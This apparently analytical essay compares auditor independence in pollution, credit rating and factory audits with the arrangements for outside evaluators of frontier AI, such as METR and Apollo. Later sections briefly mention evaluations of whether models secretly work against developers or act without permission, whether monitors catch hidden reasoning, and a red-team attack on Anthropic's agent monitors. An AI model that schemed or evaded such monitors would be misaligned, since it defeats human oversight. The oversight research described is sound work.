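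About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

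The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, it ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants that were slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer would also have little to fear from an honest evaluation if nobody was going to act on an unfavourable one.

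### What the Gujarat design cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But everyone in the new system started receiving accuracy pay at once, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the rise. Audit firms that had recently experienced a back-check also reported more accurately at plants that had hired them directly, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too. The extra income alone doesn't seem to have made auditors more honest, because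 firms working under both systems had it at every plant they audited and still reported differently under each system.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the money. If back-checks are added but plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will keep winning clients. If auditors are assigned at random but paid the old price, they can't afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

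Not knowing which parts of the package worked matters for AI, because some would be much easier to copy than others. A government or an industry fund could assign evaluators and pay them without settling how to measure danger. Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two capable teams may draw quite different abilities out of the same AI model, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence that the first team had misreported anything. If the back-checks produced most of the improvement in Gujarat, an AI scheme with only assignment and central payment could disappoint.

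### Changing who pays

In July 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers.

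S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category. This lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The rise occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay high fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The comparison shows that ratings moved towards what the new payers wanted, but it doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

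In factory inspections, who pays has a smaller effect, and who does the inspecting also matters in several ways. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The factories supplied international brands, and the auditors counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Auditors listed an average of 6.5 violations per audit, but they listed 8% fewer, or about 0.6, when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand.

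The choice of auditors mattered about as much. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses listed about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams listed about 0.35 more violations and mixed teams nearly half a violation more. Teams listed 4% fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before.

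These estimates compare audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't explain them. But nobody assigned payers or teams at random, and nobody re-inspected the factories, so a longer list of violations might reflect a stricter auditor rather than a more accurate one.

An 8% effect is far smaller than the result in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands usually seem to have controlled the choice of auditor even when a factory paid, so a lenient auditor would have pleased the factory but annoyed the brand, whose opinion mattered more. If so, who pays the auditor may matter less than who awards the next contract. For AI evaluation, this would mean that a developer's fee does less harm when someone else chooses the evaluator.

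### Auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means choosing among reviewers for the one most likely to accept. It can produce false acceptances even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly accept 20% of unsafe models, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with an unsafe model consults all three in private and publishes only a favourable report. The chance that at least one evaluator accepts the model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

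Evaluators will probably adapt as well. If clients choose the most lenient evaluator, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and strict evaluators have to relax or lose clients. This pressure depends on clients being able to leave after a bad result, so one remedy is to make leaving expensive. Duflo and colleagues mention that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment upfront, so that an agency could earn something even from a client that disliked its opinion and went elsewhere.

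Vehicle inspections show how leniency changes as clients get more choice. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and they often spend far more there on repairs than on the test.

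Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for make, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, so this is equivalent to passing a little over one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

Other explanations, such as neighbouring garages learning tricks from each other, fit the details less well. Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. The effect was concentrated in cars from before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate because it tolerates more missing data from the car's computer. New garages, which needed customers most, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

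The effect in New York may be small because competition there had already done most of the harm it could. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market and about half of the markets have only one. When a competitor entered, the pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection. For the emissions part, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so these firms failed cars on emissions about half as often. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

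The rise was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, a city with many inspection firms, and found almost no effect, as in New York. They recommend a single inspector for each market, with firms competing for the contract. If that is politically impossible, they suggest assigning drivers to inspectors and charging drivers who switch.

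Licensing several AI auditors and letting developers choose among them may not improve auditing, because auditors could compete by being lenient, as car inspectors do. The comparison is imperfect, since car inspections are nearly identical everywhere and leniency is one of the few differences customers care about. AI evaluators can also compete on skill, and some developers want to know what is wrong with their models.

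### Competition among rating agencies

Competition can affect an auditor even when clients don't shop around. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how corporate bond ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and S&P. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to measure the effect of competition on the two older agencies.

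Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less useful. This showed most clearly in S&P's ratings, which became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely as those with a better, "investment-grade" rating to default within three years when competition was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was strong.

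Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, and so gave the agencies less reason to protect it. They think shopping had little to do with this result, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't make an unfavourable rating disappear by refusing to buy it. Shopping is much easier for issuers of more complex products, such as bundles of mortgages, because they can withhold the information that an agency needs.

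They couldn't vary Fitch's growth at random, so something else about the industries might have affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. They tested several such explanations, including industry profitability and whether defaults had become harder to predict, and found no support for them. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reopened the question with further controls for other factors, so the causal claim is not settled.

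Competition doesn't always push ratings up. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which found that ratings became more informative after a second agency entered the market. An AI regulator therefore can't be sure how an extra auditor will affect standards, but it has more reason to expect lower standards than higher ones.

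### Certificates and the Grenfell Tower fire

The people who rely on a certificate are often not the people who bought it, and they may never see the evidence behind it. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues recount that auditors had certified only weeks earlier that the factory met an international standard for working conditions, which the locked exits and barred windows clearly violated.

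Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, burned in June 2017, and 72 people died. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that combustible materials were used on the building partly because the companies that made and sold them were systematically dishonest. It also criticised the British Board of Agrément, a private body that manufacturers pay to certify their building products.

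The Board had certified the type of cladding panel later used on the tower. Builders could fix the panel with rivets or fold it into a shape called a cassette, and the cassette performed far worse in fire tests by the manufacturer, Arconic. Arconic did not give the Board those results. The certificate gave readers a reassuring picture of the product in general, but the tower had cassettes. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of abstraction error in AI audits.

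The inquiry concluded that the manufacturers' deception succeeded largely because the Board was incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. The Board needed to attract and retain manufacturers as paying customers, but it also had to be rigorous enough for builders to rely on its certificates. It failed to manage that conflict. The national body that accredited the Board did not correct this failure, and the inquiry found that this body relied too heavily on the candour of the organisations it assessed.

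Grenfell shows that a certifier's leniency and a manufacturer's concealment can reinforce each other. A certifier reluctant to press a customer for missing test results is also easy to deceive. An AI evaluator that doesn't ask about earlier trials, because the question might offend, would have the same weakness. But Grenfell is a single case, and people investigated it so thoroughly because it ended in disaster. It can't show how often certifiers fail, or whether the certifier in this case would have caught the deception if someone else had paid it.

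### Bias without dishonesty

Some of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false, since they hadn't taken the measurements. But an auditor can also be biased towards a client without meaning to be.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave participants the same information about a fictional company that was for sale, and asked some to act as auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. The auditors first gave a public valuation, which could help their client in the negotiation. They then gave a private estimate of the company's true value, which the researchers rewarded for accuracy.

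The sellers' auditors privately valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, even though both groups were now rewarded only for accuracy. They seem to have believed their own biased valuations, because their private estimates should have agreed if they had only been favouring their clients in public. A brief exercise with an invented company can't tell us how large this effect is in a real audit, but it does suggest that very little attachment to a client is enough to bias an auditor's judgment.

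Familiarity may cause a similar drift. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to recheck the problems they noticed last time, and may come to see the factory as its managers do. Either could explain why teams with returning auditors listed 4% fewer violations. It is unclear from the study which explanation is right, or whether some auditors were knowingly doing the managers a favour.

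If bias is often sincere, penalties for lying will do less than their designers hope, because an auditor who believes a report doesn't think the penalty applies. Bazerman and two colleagues went further in a 2002 article, arguing in effect that auditors with a close interest in their clients can't remain impartial. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties, and the same firms did report very differently under the new system. But random assignment also weakened the ties themselves, so the result supports reform without being strong evidence against Bazerman's view.

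Having someone other than the rated firm pay doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated companies under a system where investors pay. Their ratings tended to favour their client's position, though less so if the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found a similar tendency at Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. The agency was more inclined to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns, which suits investors who want those returns but face rules that discourage them from holding low-rated bonds.

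An AI evaluator's funding could also bias it against the firm it checks. If its funders support it because they expect AI to be dangerous, it may find alarming interpretations of an ambiguous trial unusually persuasive, which would lead to false rejections rather than false acceptances.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors often reply that leniency would hurt their own business, because their opinions are valuable only if people trust them, and no single fee is worth losing that trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises this argument for rating agencies, along with evidence that who pays affects ratings anyway. Becker and Milbourn quote executives who made the argument too, including a former vice president of Moody's who in 1995 called the agency's track record its "bread and butter".

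A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose that an auditor's whole business is worth V and that one client accounts for a share s of it. The client submits a false claim. If the auditor refuses, it loses the client and keeps (1 − s) × V. If it accepts, there is a probability d that someone exposes the mistake and the entire business collapses, so it keeps (1 − d) × V on average. Refusing is better for the auditor only if:

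d > s

An auditor with a hundred equal clients should refuse if the chance of exposure is above 1%. That threshold rises to 10% with ten equal clients, and to 50% if one client provides half of the auditor's income.

This is roughly why DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better work, since they have more to lose elsewhere by pleasing one client. But the pressure to please a client depends on how much the person making the decision relies on that client, and the partner in charge of an account may rely mostly on that one even when the firm has thousands.

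The calculation overstates how much reputation restrains an auditor in one respect, because it treats money lost later as equal to money lost now. Many companies first have their bonds rated ten or twenty years before the bonds mature, so an agency can collect fees for years before anyone can judge whether its ratings were inflated. If the auditor also expects new competitors to reduce its future profits, it has less to lose from a damaged reputation, while its current fee stays the same. Becker and Milbourn use this to explain what happened after Fitch grew.

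Reputation does have some effect. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts. Analysts make short-term predictions, so their mistakes show quickly, and their income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, though the premium wasn't enough to keep auditors honest.

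This argument applies poorly to frontier AI. False acceptances are discovered slowly, which makes d small, and there are very few clients, which makes s large. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each provided an equal share of its income, it would need to expect at least a 17% chance of exposure before honesty became the more profitable choice. Auditors with plenty of other business would have more reason to be honest, as would evaluators whose donors or staff would leave if they even suspected leniency.

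An auditor can also have several conflicts of interest at once. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law severely restricted the other services that financial auditors could sell to their clients, but rating agencies' income from other services continued to create conflicts. An auditor that also sells advice to a client has a larger share s at stake than its audit fee suggests.

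### Paying auditors for what they catch

If auditors are too lenient because clients reward leniency, a government might try rewarding auditors for finding faults. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) modelled this idea for AI and concluded that it could prevent a lasting market for good auditing from forming.

In one model, 50 auditors check 50 AI companies. Auditors either invest in good methods, which sometimes detect unsafe development, or save the money and detect nothing. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, but companies see the auditor's choice before deciding how to behave. Companies gain speed by skipping safety work, at the risk of a disaster. Over time, both groups copy whatever strategies earn more. This approach is called evolutionary game theory, and it studies how behaviour spreads through a population without assuming that everyone plans ahead.

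Suppose that good auditing costs 1 more than bad auditing, and that the government pays auditors 3 for each unsafe company they catch and nothing otherwise. At first, every company is unsafe. A good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies, so it earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per audit on average. A bad auditor earns nothing, so good auditing spreads, as the government hoped.

Companies then learn to behave safely whenever they face a good auditor. The table shows an auditor's income per company after that, assuming the government later finds out about every unsafe company an auditor missed.

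| Government pays | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Every auditor the same | 2 | 3 |
| Only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Every auditor, except one that missed unsafe behaviour | 2 | 0 |

When auditors are paid for catching unsafe behaviour, the good auditor deters all the behaviour it could have been paid to catch. It loses 1 on every company, so auditors stop investing in good methods and companies stop being careful. Bova et al. call these payments "Adversarial Incentives". They recommend the arrangement in the last row, "Vigilant Incentives", because it also pays auditors for the unsafe behaviour they prevent.

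The result depends on companies being able to judge their auditors and adjust. If they couldn't, some would continue to take risks and good auditors would continue to catch them. The result also depends on good auditing deterring companies enough to change what they do. Where the danger is low and safety work slows companies down a lot, the model predicts that effective auditors cause a different problem by holding back development that would have done little harm. Bova et al. point out that governments will have to design payments before they know which situation they are in.

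Paying auditors for each fault they report might also give them a reason to report doubtful ones, which would replace false acceptances with false rejections. Gujarat's accuracy pay avoided this because an auditor could earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

Gujarat also had the back-checks that the recommended scheme needs. A government can withhold payment for a missed fault only if it learns of the fault, and the engineering colleges could usually find missed faults within weeks. If an AI auditor misses a dangerous ability and nobody repeats the test, the government will keep paying the auditor as if it had done the job well.

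## AI evaluators who depend on the developer for money, access and permission to publish

An evaluator can depend heavily on an AI developer even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR, one of the main outside evaluators of frontier AI, accepts no funding from AI companies, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. METR can publish what it learns from that access only after the developer has removed anything their agreement lets the company keep secret.

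### How dependence can soften a finding

An auditor in the previous section lowered its acceptance threshold from 90% to 30% because every refusal cost it 6 units in fees. The threat of losing access can lower an evaluator's threshold in the same way. Suppose an unpaid evaluator values its access to a developer's systems at 20 units, and believes that an unfavourable report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to shut it out. Each unfavourable report then reduces the expected value of its access by 6 units, and its threshold falls to the same 30%.

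The figure of 20 units is invented, but access could easily be worth a lot to an evaluator. Without it, an evaluator can test only publicly available models and would probably find it harder to attract researchers and donors who want to know what happens inside the companies.

An evaluator can also depend on the developer financially in ways other than a fee. An evaluator that holds shares in the developer stands to lose money if its report delays a launch. A consultancy may hope to earn much more from other work for the developer than from the evaluation, and the owners of an evaluation start-up may hope the developer will buy the company.

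A developer that controls publication can make a report more favourable even when the evaluator is willing to criticize it. Suppose an evaluator reaches ten findings, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the developer removes two of the unfavourable ones as confidential. The eight findings that readers see are all true, but 75% of them are favourable instead of 60%. In terms of DeAngelo's formula, the evaluator discovered the faults and was willing to report them, but the developer lowered the chance that anyone would read about them. An evaluator that expects this may also spend less time on questions whose answers it couldn't publish.

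Evaluators' friendships with a developer's staff matter too, and a contract can do little about them. Participants in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman became biased after briefly acting for one side of an invented sale. An evaluator whose friends built the model knows them as careful people and may sincerely interpret an ambiguous trial in their favour. But friends inside a company can also tell an evaluator where to look, so an evaluator without them might miss more.

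### METR's account of its own compromises

The most direct evidence that these pressures affect AI evaluation comes from an evaluator's description of its own decisions. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, but had no right to approve the final report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

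METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any participating company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the option to leave without notice. It also influenced smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

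Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. But if METR left out weak claims only when they were unfavourable to a company, the report would be biased towards the companies even though every sentence in it was defensible. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account shows that any of them changed. Its openness about compromising is no reason to think it does so more than other evaluators, who may not have written about it.

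Letting a company withdraw without public notice is harder to defend. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. They can treat a company's silence as a bad sign only if they know it had the chance to speak.

### Independence under the White House accord

The White House accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, but each company picks its own and the accord doesn't define "independent". A company could therefore choose an evaluator that it pays, that sells it other services or that employs its former staff, and still say it had kept its promise.

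OpenAI's first use of the commitment shows how much the word can cover. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling its promises under the accord, which he finds plausible. But according to OpenAI, Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work may well make models safer, but an audit would do much more to help outsiders decide whether to believe OpenAI.

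Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who evaluate AI for a living, argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A developer that invites an unpaid evaluator still sets the terms, and one that commissions and pays an evaluator also creates a conflict of interest. They conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and they worry that putting evaluators inside those companies will make this reliance seem normal.

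Two of these four critics work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, and would probably benefit from rules that required more outside evaluation. Their description is therefore worth checking against actual agreements, which mostly support it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But in September the company had already named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier headline from the same news site, according to which Anthropic is paying the firm and said in its announcement that this is not how evaluation should work.

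Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run its evaluation work may be more exposed. Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as the start of a full-service evaluation practice, and a new practice with one prominent client depends on that client for most of its reputation and perhaps most of its income. An audit partner who relies on a single account faces the same problem, even if the firm has thousands of accounts.

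### The negotiations over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the discussions.

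According to Stan's summary, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the report didn't apply to all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

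Anthropic's exception for new firms may apply to Faculty, although Stan's summary doesn't name the firms. If it does, Faculty, which depends on Anthropic for a fee, also needs its permission to publish, and is the evaluator least able to risk a dispute with Anthropic over either.

The companies say they worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable fear, and a company can have it without wanting to hide danger. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a developer trained a model would help a competitor, but also an evaluator trying to judge whether the training encouraged deception. If the developer redacts those details, even if only to protect its secrets, it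 also removes evidence about safety.

Some of the protections under discussion would make evaluators more dependent on the developer. One proposal was to have the company's staff watch embedded teams. The developer would then know which problems a team was pursuing before the team had written anything, and employees might talk less freely. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also make each team dependent on a single developer. By the earlier calculation, honesty is more profitable for an auditor with one client only if exposure is certain.

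### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR two days after the Reuters story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports and limited its redactions to narrow categories set in advance.

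METR was already finishing a different study at Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The table compares these two arrangements with the terms Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI in November.

| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Six people | Six people |
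| Length | Eleven weeks | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Internal data, about fifteen interviews and a private risk report | Laptops, offices and tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff |
| What the developer can remove | Any non-public information | Set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
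| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them | Also whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Payment terms also vary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the eleven-week study but received free tokens, the units AI companies charge by when people use their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Transluce.

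The eleven-week study shows how a broad right to redact can keep readers from checking a result. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Readers deciding which figure to believe can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

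METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and the headline result was uncomfortable for Anthropic because it led to calls for new regulation. The redactions therefore don't seem to have hidden bad news, but they prevent anyone outside the two organisations from checking the conclusions against the full evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second expert's opinion would be most useful.

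Even so, evaluators now have more freedom than they did in 2025, when OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, a member of METR's technical staff, listed the resulting cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He wrote that the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

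### OpenAI's pilots and their critics

Apollo's task at OpenAI is to assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. The claims are that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

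An unusual term in the agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test before a model went into internal use. If Apollo can't confirm this from records and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest, but not that anyone mentioned a skipped test.

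The attestation rule is sensible because employees can be wrong or out of date, but it may also discourage them from talking. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few people could have known about the skipped test, OpenAI may be able to guess who mentioned it.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts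 Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

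Both sides can be right, since an evaluator can have deep access in one area and none in another. How much the gaps matter depends on the claim. Apollo can test whether monitors detect a model's hidden reasoning by running experiments on the models and monitors it receives. The claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to check, because a single incident anywhere in the company would make it false. An evaluator could miss that incident if the person who remembers it isn't on the approved list or if the discussion of it is on Slack.

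METR's part in the pilots has similar limits. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and will see model checkpoints and monitoring records. A favourable result would apply only to that run, and a reader who extended it to OpenAI's other models would make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Transluce, the fourth organisation, had already published its own proposals for assessments of this kind.

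Goodfire has a different potential conflict. Mowshowitz relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners now know roughly how much a good relationship with OpenAI could be worth to them, and it is far more than any plausible evaluation fee. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

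### The dispute over METR's independence

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he named METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not.

The objection Gyges considers most serious concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Under those rules, for example, accountants would have a conflict if they or their managers had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges doesn't document any such case at METR, and suggests that METR could answer the charge by hiring an accounting firm to review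 its conflicts publicly.

Gyges also questions METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are the companies' main product and may be worth millions of dollars. Its funding has indirect links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, once supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

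METR's disclosures address some of this. Its website lists many donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose in its reports any that it can't remove. But the donation rule alone doesn't exclude investors, so it doesn't settle the point about Coefficient Giving. METR also acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens that a developer gives only for its own evaluation provide access to the system being tested, but tokens for METR's general work save it money, which makes them more like a donation.

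METR's possible biases could work in different directions. Friends at Anthropic might make METR more lenient towards that company than towards its rivals. Donors who support METR because they fear that humans will lose control of AI might make it more alarmed about every company. If METR had both biases, a reader who looked only at its overall tone might think they had cancelled out. It would be better to have an evaluator with different friends and donors repeat one of METR's assessments.

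The case for METR rests mainly on skill. Gyges worries about whether METR will report a fault, but its defenders point out that few others could find one. In March 2026, one of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that this turned up several new vulnerabilities. A fully independent accounting firm with no experience of AI agents might have found none of them. There is also some evidence that METR will report faults. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly disagrees with the company on one point.

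Skill doesn't help much if there are too few skilled people. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six at Anthropic is equivalent to about a quarter of them, and METR has agreed to two assessments at OpenAI as well. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point to reporters when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.)

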